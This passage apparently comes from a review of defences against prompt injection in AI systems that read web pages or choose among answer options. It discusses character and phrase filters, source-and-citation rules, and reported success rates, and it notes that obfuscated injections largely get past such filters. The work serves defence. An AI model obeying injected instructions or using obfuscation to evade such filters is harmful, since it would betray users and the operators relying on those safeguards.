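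Such limits are also necessary because no character filter stops an injection written in ordinary letters, and all the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed were written that way. Guo and Wei recommend adding rules about which sources a system may use and requiring answers to cite them. They acknowledge that cleaning pages can make a system miss relevant pages, and that requiring citations can leave more questions unanswered.

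Deleting suspicious sentences as well as characters helps only to a point. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) describes attacks on models that choose an answer from a list of options, and two filters against those attacks. One filter deletes all format characters and variation selectors, folds lookalike letters, and removes sentences that match a list of typical injection phrases. The other was built from four known kinds of attack, including injections and leaked answers. In one set of results, the best defence cut the success rate of injections and leaked answers from 22.9% to 6.5%, but the best defence against obfuscated injections, which were not among the four, cut their success rate only from 15.5% to 9.9%.
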